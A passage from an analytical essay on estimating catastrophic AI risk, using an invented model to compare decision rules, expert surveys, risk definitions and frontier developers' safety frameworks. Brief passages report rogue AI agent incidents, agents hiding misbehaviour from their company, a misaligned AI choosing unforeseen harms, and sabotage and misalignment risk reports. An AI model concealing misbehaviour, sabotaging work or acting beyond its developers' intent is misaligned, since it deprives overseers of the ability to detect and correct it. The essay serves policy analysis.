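The simplest approach is to keep the range as an interval probability and check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose again that the developer sets a limit of 1 in 1 million a year on the probability of any harm that could kill more than 1,000 people at once. If all three estimates were above the limit, or all below it, the disagreement would make no difference. For harm B, the lowest estimate is within the limit and the other two exceed it, so the interval doesn't determine whether the harm is allowed.

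Info-gap theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, turns the problem round. Ben-Haim sat on the committee that wrote the Society for Risk Analysis's glossary, which defines an info-gap as the difference between what people know and what they need to know to reach their goals. Instead of asking how likely the pandemic is, the developer asks how wrong its best estimate could be before an option breaks the limit. Taking the middle expert's 1 in 100,000 as the best estimate:

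- Releasing the model as it is breaks the limit already.
- Better refusals, which cut the chance to 1 in 1 million, just meet the limit, with no room for error.
- Allowing access only to vetted scientists, if that cut the chance a thousandfold to 1 in 100 million, would meet the limit even if the best estimate were 100 times too low.

The highest expert estimate is exactly 100 times the middle one, so all three experts would find restricted access acceptable even though they disagree about the probability. The method's weakness is that it measures the room for error from a best estimate, which may be very far from the truth under deep uncertainty.

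Robust decision methods look for an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. One version minimises regret, which is the difference between an option's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. Suppose the better refusals and a vaccination programme cost the same, and the developer can pay for only one. The refusals would prevent 90% of expected pandemic deaths, and the vaccination programme would save 50 lives a year. The table gives the regret in expected deaths a year.

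| Option | Lowest expert is right | Middle expert is right | Highest expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better refusals | 49.9 | 41 | 0 |
| Vaccination programme | 0 | 0 | 850 |

The vaccination programme is better if either the lowest or the middle expert is right. But the worst regret is 850 deaths with the programme and about 50 with the refusals, so a developer that minimises its worst regret chooses the refusals. It can do this without weighting the experts, but it still has to decide who counts as an expert. Otherwise, in a milder form of Pascal's mugging, a fourth person with an extreme enough estimate could justify almost any safeguard.

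The precautionary principle, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also invokes, is the bluntest of these rules. In a common version, if an activity could have serious consequences and the science is uncertain, people should take precautions or not go ahead. Weak knowledge about a severe harm then becomes a reason for caution instead of an excuse for delay. But withholding a model can also have serious and uncertain consequences, for example if the model would have helped doctors stop a natural epidemic. The principle also doesn't specify how severe the harm must be, or how much evidence people need before they act. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the crudest version, in which merely being able to imagine the end of the world justifies the strictest possible regulation.

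Each of these rules still requires a judgement about the limit, the best estimate or which experts to use. This is better than choosing between two averages, because a regulator or the public can see these judgements and argue with them.

### An interval for a hiring tool

Some researchers have already applied these ideas to AI, though to ordinary harms. Wilson and colleagues reviewed how scientists test hiring software for unfairness. Of 21 common measures, 20 described how severe the unfairness was and one described a probability. Three-quarters of the 28 sets of results gave single figures without indicating how much they might vary. The researchers' initial review found no study that formally described epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge.

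They then re-analysed an experiment in which language models ranked the résumés of equally qualified candidates, whose names suggested different races and genders. For one model, they compared how often white men and Black men reached the top 50. Under a legal rule of thumb, the result is discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. The result was discriminatory by this rule in 55.4% of cases (95% confidence interval 54.1% to 56.7%).

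The interval is narrow because the researchers had many rankings. But nobody has shown that 80% is the right threshold. When the researchers used 66.6%, the largest ratio that would be statistically significant among 50 candidates, only 20.7% of the cases counted as discriminatory. They therefore suggested describing the probability of harm as between 19.67% and 56.70%. Random variation accounts for less than 3 percentage points of that range, and most of the rest comes from disagreement about what counts as harm. They still graded the knowledge as weak because the experiment simplified real hiring, for example by leaving out human reviewers.

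Wilson and colleagues put the results on a one-page "AI Risk Report Card", with separate boxes for severity, random variation and missing knowledge. Its overall rating is "very high risk", which they explain as moderate harm combined with high uncertainty. Raising the rating when knowledge is weak gives a developer a reason to find out more. But if moderate unfairness in a hiring tool already counts as very high risk, the scale has little room above that for a pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the card helps people make better decisions.

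The method would be harder to apply to harm B. A researcher can have a model rank résumés thousands of times and count the unfair results, but can't run thousands of attempts to cause a pandemic.

### Imagining catastrophes

When there are no past cases to count, analysts can work with hypothetical ones. Insurers already do this for terrorism. In 2024 the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the explosive and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for frontier AI. One group would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist who uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it on New York subway trains. Insurance underwriters would then estimate its probability and cost. An agency would add their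 figures to its estimate of the total risk, publish the result, and commission the next story.

The purpose is to think of events that nobody has yet imagined. Carpenter and colleagues worry about what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen.

Their mathematical model comes from insurance. If N catastrophes happen in a period and their losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, then:

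total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

expected loss per year = λ × ξ

Here λ is the average number of catastrophes a year and ξ is the average loss in each. An analyst who relies on history estimates λ by dividing the number of past events by the number of years. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the answer is zero. The model is a little kinder to analysts who don't take part in organised speculation, and assumes that they think of an imagined catastrophe anyway with probability π. On average, their estimate is then too low by:

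(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Using the middle expert's estimate for harm B, λ × ξ is 10 deaths a year. If such analysts have a 20% chance of thinking of the pandemic, they underestimate the loss by 8 deaths a year on average. They also underestimate how widely losses could vary.

This formula measures the error against the underwriters' own estimate, not against the truth, so it can't show that the underwriters are right. With the highest expert's estimate, the same formula gives a shortfall of 800 deaths, and the stories don't help determine whether 8 or 800 is closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the underwriters' figures for losses, but assume that these mistakes average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that never happen.

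The method is better supported for listing events than for estimating their probabilities. In the terms of the risk description, it enlarges C′. A detailed story also shows where someone could have stopped the attack, for example when the terrorist asked the model for help or looked for a laboratory. It also makes sense to separate the storytellers from the underwriters, because a writer who has spent a month on a catastrophe may come to find it likely, while the underwriters can read the same story and give it a probability close to zero.

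Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but one successful attack may inspire others. Terrorists could read the published stories. A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might deliberately choose a kind of harm that people had not imagined, so the researchers suggest keeping some scenarios secret. There will also be events that nobody has thought of, however many stories people write.

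### Asking 272 experts

If three experts are too few, a developer could ask hundreds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

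The survey covered 24 types of AI risk. Experts rated only those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

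The average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, those two estimates fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These figures are far higher than any of the three estimates for harm B. The highest of those estimates, 1 in 1,000 a year, comes to only about 0.5% over five years. But the survey's category of weapons and cyberattacks is much broader than a pandemic, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their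 participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

The published averages also conceal a lot of disagreement. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% shows how uncertain the average is, not how far apart the experts are. An average of 21% could mean that everybody answered 21%, or that a quarter answered 78% and the rest 2%. According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. They still disagreed after reading one another's reasons in the second and third rounds. Knowledge about those risks is weak by Flage and Aven's criteria, however many people answer the survey.

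Nobody can combine the 24 figures into an overall probability either, because the categories overlap. A single AI-designed weapon could belong to two or three of them. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but overlapping categories aren't independent. The survey had no question about the overall probability.

The results are still useful for decisions that don't depend on the exact number. Saeri and colleagues argue that many systems for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Even if the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is 100 times too high, the five-year chance would be 0.21%, or about 1 in 2,400 a year, which few industries would accept for an accident that could kill a million people. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should invest in safeguards, but it could not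 use the survey to choose between 337 deaths a year and 10.

### Evidence from incidents

Real incidents are better evidence than opinions, but it isn't obvious what we can learn about large failures from small ones. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most were from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

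A single such case is enough to show that a type of failure is possible. After that, nobody can assign the failure a negligible probability on the grounds that agents don't behave that way. Investigators can also work out how each case happened and which safeguard failed.

The company's count of 19 published failures isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. That would also require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, how many failures the company missed, and how it chose which failures to publish. If the total rises next year, the agents may have become worse, the company may have deployed more of them, or its monitoring may have improved. The count also leaves out any misbehavior that an agent hid from the company, the kind of failure that would worry safety researchers most.

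Incidents can improve an estimate for one step in a chain of events, such as the middle expert's 1 in 10 chance that an attacker gets detailed help from the model. If the expert doubled that figure after reading reports of people getting round the model's refusals, the estimated probability of a pandemic would double to 1 in 50,000 a year. But the reports would contain no information about laboratories or hospitals. The 19 OpenAI cases are more relevant to loss of control than to harm B, because they concern agents' actions rather than attackers' requests.

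The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence. Suppose the developer gives each expert's estimate a third of the weight and then observes ten years without a pandemic. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of the highest estimate should fall from 33.3% to 33.1%. Ruling out a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a pandemic, and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

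## Should benefits count as part of risk?

The hypothetical developer expects its model to save 50 lives a year. ISO 31000 counts both good and bad surprises as risks, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 counts only harm.

People often merge three questions about benefits: whether they belong in the definition of risk, whether they should affect decisions, and whether one group's gain can make up for another group's loss. The answers can differ, so a safety engineer can leave benefits out of the definition and still weigh them before approving a product. A board that weighs benefits doesn't have to accept that saving a patient in one country makes up for killing a stranger in another.

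### One process for threats and opportunities

Project managers have keenly supported counting opportunities as part of risk, and call them upside risk. In 2000 the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, defined a risk as an uncertain event or condition that would have "a positive or negative effect on a project objective". According to PMI's *Risk management, Maslow, and memetics*, several other leading standards reflect the same broad definition.

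For a builder, a late delivery of steel is a threat and a dry spring is an opportunity. *The double life of risk* describes opportunities and threats as the same "apart from the sign of the impact". A team can therefore list threats and opportunities in one meeting, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and put someone in charge of it.

Hillson (2019), in *Why Should We Include Opportunity?*, gives five reasons for including opportunities in risk management. Three are complying with standards, satisfying clients' contracts and keeping up with leading firms. These are reasons to follow a definition that others have adopted, whether or not it is a good one. The fourth is that senior managers like anything that promises success. Hillson thinks the best reason is the practical benefits. Staff already know the process, they spend time looking for opportunities they would otherwise miss,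 and their reserves for unexpected costs become more realistic. He does not measure these benefits.

Counting benefits as part of risk can shrink a project's reserves. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of costing $100,000 more than planned and a 30% chance of costing $50,000 less. A manager who counts only the threat might set aside its expected cost of $20,000, while one who also counts the possible saving would set aside $5,000. The smaller sum is about right on average for a company with hundreds of such projects. But a single project with $5,000 in reserve will be $95,000 short if only the threat occurs.

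In *Danger ahead?*, Hatfield and Hillson (2008) debated whether risk analysis should include opportunities. Hillson argued that planners already include optimistic estimates of time and cost, which make sense only if the project could go better than planned. Hatfield, who writes about project management, replied that upside risks only offset a larger set of threats, and that very few projects would have enough of them to need no reserve.

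The best argument for counting benefits as part of frontier AI risk is that doing nothing can also cause harm. If the model refused every medical question, 50 people a year would die. A list of opportunities could include these people, whom a list of harms leaves out. But this developer's objectives are revenue and market share, so under ISO 31000 it would record them only as a source of sales.

### Objections to upside risk

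In *The Failure of Risk Management*, Hubbard (2020) rejects the idea that risk can be a good thing. Hubbard uses "uncertainty" to mean that more than one outcome is possible, and "risk" to mean that some of the possible outcomes are bad. "Uncertainty" therefore already covers good and bad outcomes together. Using "risk" for both leaves people without a word for the bad ones, and specialists in different fields may not notice that they mean different things by the word.

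ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, has published a joke test of upside risk. It suggests that managers fill their next report on the top five risks with good news, such as a tornado not hitting the data centre, and ask executives whether to avoid, transfer or mitigate it. The test is a little unfair, because a tornado that misses is only the absence of a threat. Hillson would look for an opportunity the company could act on, such as a cheaper supplier.

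Hillson sums up risk as "uncertainty that matters". Hatfield replied with a more serious complaint, that this definition would make all of project management part of risk management. At a frontier developer, the team responsible for preventing a pandemic could also become responsible for sales opportunities.

People can look for good surprises without calling them risks. According to *Uncertainty* (2005), an article about running risk meetings, managers asked for "risks" usually start talking about current problems, and asking about "uncertainty" works better when good outcomes matter too. *Embracing Uncertainty in DoD Acquisition* (2010), on buying equipment for the US military, places threats and opportunities on one scale but keeps the word "risk" for threats.

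Safety specialists make the same separation. *How Does Your Organization Define Risk, and Why Does It Matter?* (American Society of Safety Professionals, 2022) presents Bruce Lyon and Georgi Popov's view that risk is the potential for adverse outcomes and opportunity is the potential for favourable ones. Safety engineers usually assess the harm first and weigh the benefits afterwards. A cancer drug damages the liver just as much whether or not it shrinks the tumour, and a doctor needs to know both facts before prescribing it. Assessing harm and benefits separately also makes it harder for enthusiasm about the benefits to influence the estimate of the harm.

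The FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for expressing cybersecurity losses in money, wants companies to estimate losses separately from gains. It argues that executives already give gains plenty of attention but usually lack a good estimate of losses. With that estimate, they can divide the expected return by the value at risk, the loss that a company is expected to exceed with only a small probability, often 1%.

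That formula would be a dangerous choice for rare catastrophes. With a cut-off of 1% a year, the invented model's value at risk is 18 deaths, all from bad medical advice. It stays at 18 even if the pandemic has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the highest expert estimate, because that probability is too low to change the result. The developer would have assessed harm before benefits, as it should, but its measure of harm would leave out a pandemic that could kill a million people.

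### A middle position

Unlike ISO 31000, the Society for Risk Analysis counts something as a risk only if at least one possible outcome is undesirable. Suppose someone who wants to be richer receives a free lottery ticket. The ticket is a risk under ISO 31000, because its effect on that objective is uncertain, but not under the Society's definition, because the owner can't lose anything. Paying $2 for the ticket would be a risk under the Society's definition too, and a description of that risk could include the jackpot. The Society defines opportunity separately, as something that could lead to desirable consequences.

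Releasing the invented model is a risk by this definition because it could kill people, and an analyst may describe the 50 rescues alongside the deaths. This compromise is sensible because it excludes cases with only good outcomes without hiding the lives that would be lost by not releasing the model. But the definition doesn't specify whether to subtract the rescues from the deaths. Whether an outcome is "undesirable" also depends on what it is compared with. If the model saved 30 people instead of the expected 50, the developer might call that undesirable, though it is better than saving nobody.

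### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines the two traditions in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. Its opening chapter, *Framing Risk*, defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST adds that the consequences can be "positive, negative, or both", and cites ISO 31000.

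NIST then gives a narrower definition for bad outcomes, in which risk depends on the magnitude and likelihood of the harm. This is close to Guide 51's definition, although NIST adapted it from a US government circular. It omits ISO's reference to objectives, and NIST includes harm to individuals, society and the planet, so the developer couldn't treat the pandemic only as lost revenue.

Taken literally, NIST's broad definition would make a large and likely benefit a high risk. NIST tells organisations to give their highest risks the most urgent attention, presumably meaning their greatest dangers. Because its definition also covers benefits, NIST writes "negative risk" in several places to make clear that it means danger.

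NIST doesn't settle how to weigh benefits against harm. It warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, and leaves organisations to decide how much risk they will bear to achieve their objectives. But it says development and deployment should stop safely where "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage them well enough. It makes no exception for a system with large benefits, so saving 50 lives would not be a reason to continue. However, NIST gives no minimum probability for a risk to count as "present", so the developer could dispute that word just as it could dispute "material" in California's law.

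NIST is revising the framework. The White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST's notice of the revision mentions no change to the definition of risk, and the 2023 wording was still current in August 2026. NIST also released a plan in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

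### Subtracting deaths from rescues

Whatever the developer calls the 50 rescues, it can include them in its decision. The simplest way is to subtract the expected deaths:

net lives saved a year = 50 − 10 − expected pandemic deaths

| Probability of the pandemic in a year | Expected pandemic deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (lowest expert) | 0.1 | 39.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 (middle expert and geometric mean) | 10 | 30 |
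| 1 in 25,000 (break-even) | 40 | 0 |
| 1 in 2,970 (arithmetic mean) | 337 | −297 |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest expert) | 1,000 | −960 |

Releasing the model saves a net 30 lives a year if the analyst takes the geometric mean of the three experts' estimates, but causes a net 297 deaths a year with the arithmetic mean. The medical figures matter much less. If the model saved only 25 people, the release would still save a net 5 lives with the geometric mean. If it saved 100, the release would still cause a net 247 deaths with the arithmetic mean. So the answer depends on the pandemic estimate, which is the least reliable number in the calculation.

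Experience is unlikely to correct a mistake. Suppose the arithmetic mean is right and the model stays in use for three years. There is a 99.9% chance that no pandemic happens. The decision to release the model would then look good despite being a bad one, because the developer could point to about 120 lives saved and no deaths from a virus.

The developer can also change the model instead of accepting or rejecting it as it is. Better refusals would cut the chance of a pandemic to a tenth, as before. If they didn't affect the medical answers, the release would save a net 39 lives a year with the geometric mean and about 6 with the arithmetic mean. The choice of average would no longer determine whether the release does more good than harm, but the release would still cause a net loss of 60 lives a year if the expert with the highest estimate is right. Weighing benefits supports adding the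 safeguard, whereas a developer that only wanted to reduce harm might withdraw the model.

### Who gains and who loses

The net figure doesn't show who lives and who dies. Suppose the model has 100 million users, all the medical effects fall on them, and a pandemic would fall evenly on the world's 8 billion people. Using the arithmetic mean, the expected results each year are:

- users: 40 lives saved by the medical uses, minus about 4 pandemic deaths, for a net gain of about 36
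- everyone else: about 333 pandemic deaths and no medical benefit

The release makes the average user safer even though it causes a net 297 deaths. Every customer in a survey could say they wanted it, and with good reason. NIST notes that the people an AI system harms aren't always its users, and that the same system can affect different groups differently.

There is a good case for letting some people's gains offset other people's losses. Governments do this whenever they build a road, which will save some patients by getting them to hospital sooner but also kill some pedestrians. If every policy had to leave nobody worse off, governments could do very little. Over many such decisions, most people can also expect to gain more than they lose.

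That last argument works better for roads than for the invented model. The pedestrian uses roads too, and can vote against the government that built this one. Many of the people a pandemic would kill live in countries where the developer sells nothing. They had no say in the release, and they can't be compensated once they are dead. The developer decides for them and earns revenue from the release. Harm A is easier to justify, because the users who might receive bad advice are also the ones who might receive a life-saving diagnosis. But they can accept that gamble only if the developer tells them about it.

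A developer that weighs benefits against risks, as Anthropic does, could publish each group's gains and losses alongside the total. Outsiders could then see the tradeoff between groups, though this wouldn't settle whether it was fair.

### Should catastrophes be exempt?

Some people would go further and say that no benefit can offset an irreversible catastrophe. "Irreversible" needs a narrow meaning here, because every death is irreversible, including the 10 a year from bad advice. If it means a disaster from which humanity could never recover, human extinction qualifies, but harm B probably doesn't. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but the societies it struck recovered.

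The strongest argument for an exemption is that a mistake about a catastrophe is permanent, while estimates of benefits are easy to inflate. If the developer claimed that its model would save 1,000 lives a year instead of 50, the release would show a net gain of 653 lives even with 337 expected pandemic deaths. A company that profits from the release can usually find a hopeful estimate. The pandemic might already have happened by the time anyone learned that the cures had not arrived, and an extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

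Delay is also easier to recover from. Suppose the model will be obsolete in three years, and the developer could use the first year to add the better refusals. Compared with an immediate release, waiting would result in a net loss of 12 lives over the three years with the geometric mean, and a net saving of about 900 with the arithmetic mean. A supporter of netting can answer that this calculation favours caution even with the benefits included, so no exemption is needed. But that result depends on the assumed benefits being modest.

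The strongest argument against an exemption is that holding a model back can also lead to a catastrophe. Suppose the invented model would help doctors contain natural outbreaks, reducing the yearly chance of a natural pandemic that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000. By the middle expert's estimate, releasing it would prevent ten times as many pandemics of that size as it caused. A rule that counted only the catastrophes a developer might cause would forbid the release and make a pandemic more likely. An absolute rule would also forbid almost everything, since nobody can show that the probability of a disaster is zero.

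Both arguments have some merit, and a limit on probability partly addresses them. The developer would have to bring the chance of a catastrophe below the limit, whatever the benefits, before weighing benefits against the remaining risk. Touzet and colleagues found a similar combination in all five industries they compared, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each industry requires firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events and uses probabilities to assess other events. The researchers warn that such guarantees are hard to give for AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

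Benefits still affect where a limit is set, because people who want electricity will accept a higher limit for power stations than people who don't. But society can weigh those benefits when it sets the limit, before any particular company has a product to sell. The natural-outbreak case remains a problem. A regulator could deal with it by applying the limit to the total chance of a catastrophe with and without the model. That would require two estimates of rare events instead of one, and the estimate of the chance without the model would come from a developer with a reason to make it large.

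## What do frontier developers' frameworks count as risk?

The frontier safety frameworks that developers have written for themselves contain few probabilities of catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger safeguards whatever the estimated probability of harm. For example, a company may add safeguards once a model can help someone with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon. Testers can look for that ability before release, but they can't find out how many people will try to use it.

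The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had five versions between February and July 2026, and version 3.4 was still the latest in early November. The wording described below for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta comes from 2025 editions, and the companies may have changed it since.

### How bad a harm has to be

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Harm B, the invented pandemic that kills 1 million people, far exceeds this threshold. Harm A, the bad medical advice that kills about 10 people a year, would take two centuries to kill 2,000. An accident that killed 200 people at once could count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, without meeting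 OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the worst harm advanced AI might do, such as endangering humanity's survival or causing "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It addresses statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance documents. The policy therefore doesn't have to change whenever a legislature picks a new figure, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what counts as catastrophic. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people, and the world's governments and food supplies survived. Someone could reasonably doubt whether a pandemic one-seventh as deadly would destabilise global systems.

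Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those that could cause events at least comparable to the COVID-19 pandemic, so harm B would fall short. Its threshold for known kinds of weapon requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which harm B would probably meet.

In 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta also described the harm in words. Google DeepMind referred to severe harm, and Meta to large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.

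### Capability in place of probability

The developers' thresholds for biological weapons are similar. OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if the model gives meaningful help to novices (people with a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a "Critical" model, which might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, it also requires them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Before releasing a model that reaches one, it wants a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

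Thresholds like these let the invented developer act without settling the argument between its three experts. If testers find that the model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, the developer has to add safeguards whether the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000.

The developer has to consider probability again when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This concerns a change in probability, but Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly". If better refusals cut the chance of the pandemic to 1 in 1 million a year, one reader could call that insignificant, while another could point out that this pandemic would not happen at all without the model.

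Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to expected loss. In the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first threshold for biological and similar weapons if it helps attackers with low or medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Taken literally, this would require the developer to multiply probabilities by deaths, and to choose between 10 and 337 expected deaths a year for harm B. The framework contains no such calculation, so "expected harm" seems to describe what testers should worry about rather than a quantity they should compute.

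Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has also become harder. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Both companies took precautions because they were in doubt, without needing a probability.

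### Meta's four tests

Meta starts from outcomes instead of abilities. In the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier AI Framework*, it listed disasters it wanted to prevent, involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. To be listed, an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI published nearly the same tests for choosing which dangers to track, and added that a danger must be measurable.

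An outcome is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway to it. The invented pandemic passes this test, because even the expert who puts its probability at 1 in 10 million can describe how it would happen. It would also pass at 1 in 1,000, so the test ignores a 10,000-fold difference in probability. The test excludes disasters whose pathway nobody can describe. These could include a disaster caused by an AI system that has taken control of a city's water supply and might do anything next, as well as every disaster that nobody has yet imagined.

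Requiring outcomes to be catastrophic excludes harm A. This is reasonable in a policy about disasters, provided someone else at the company is responsible for medical advice.

The "net new" test excludes outcomes that people could already bring about, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools. Suppose a few expert laboratories could start a pandemic without help, and a model doubles the number that succeed. Expected deaths double, but the test excludes the outcome because it isn't new. The test also depends on what counts as an existing tool. If last year's models count, and each model makes an attack a fifth more likely than the one before, no single model adds much, yet after ten models an attack is more than six times as likely. OpenAI partly avoids this second problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

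An outcome is instantaneous if people feel its effects at once, and irremediable if nobody has a feasible way to put it right. A pandemic takes months to spread, so it meets the "instantaneous or irremediable" test only if it is irremediable, and a developer could argue that a vaccine would be a remedy. The test excludes most of the slow damage that Kasirzadeh describes, because each disruption looks repairable until too many have happened.

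Meta's list excludes any outcome that fails even one of the four tests. Meta can fairly argue that a short list lets its staff study each scenario properly, and that a list of everything that might go wrong would be useless.

Meta uses the tests only to decide which outcomes to look for. It stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the danger. If the model gives significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta does not release it. If two rival companies had models that could each guide someone through making a weapon, neither model would "uniquely" enable the attack, because the other would also make it possible.

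### Absolute and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, whereas absolute risk is measured without that comparison. Meta's framework largely counts marginal risk, because it uses the terms "net new" and "uniquely enable". Google DeepMind's does too, because it uses the word "additional".

Suppose ten companies have released models as capable as the invented developer's, and the yearly chance that any of the ten helps to cause the pandemic is the middle expert's 1 in 100,000. If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try the other nine, so withdrawing one model would reduce the chance by only 2%. Each company can then truthfully report a marginal risk of 1 in 5 million a year, or 0.2 expected deaths. The ten reports add up to 2 expected deaths a year, although the models together cause 10. If each company had to keep its marginal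 risk below 1 in 1 million a year, all ten would comply even though their combined risk was ten times that limit.

Anthropic used to make commitments about absolute risk. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, it set out the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and promised to pause if it could not put them in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that the risk from the whole industry is what matters to society. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

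The policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for every developer. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

In the ten-company example, Anthropic's argument is correct for one company acting alone, because withdrawing one model would save only 0.2 lives a year. But all ten companies could make the same argument, and if they did, none would withdraw its model. The argument also depends on the rivals' models being no harder to misuse. If the other nine reliably refused dangerous requests, withdrawing the tenth would prevent most of the expected deaths.

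Anthropic has set some limits on its own use of the marginal risk argument. It promises to assess, in a regular Risk Report, the absolute risk left after safeguards and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if Anthropic's contribution is small. If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the chief executive.

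Anthropic also promises that if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development if necessary. If all its competitors could make such an argument, it would match their safeguards or delay until it could. These promises cover the cases where pausing would do the most good. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether it is in one of them, because companies keep their unreleased models secret.

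OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### Anthropic's rating of its own risk

When it introduced Risk Reports, Anthropic said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August 2026 report, which covers the period to 15 July, gives its overall ratings in words. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

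The reasoning behind that rating has the form of expected loss. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the report treats risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to stop. It divides misalignment into kinds that Anthropic knows about, unknown kinds that would show up in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each of them:

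risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

For example, if an unknown kind of misalignment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, would kill 1 million people, and got past safeguards 1% of the time, the expected loss would be 10 deaths. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses phrases instead of numbers. One heading describes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment as "very unlikely", and another describes the resulting harm as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Those phrases can't be multiplied to get "low". Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would calculate it, and notes that there seems to be no strict boundary between "very low", "low" and "medium".

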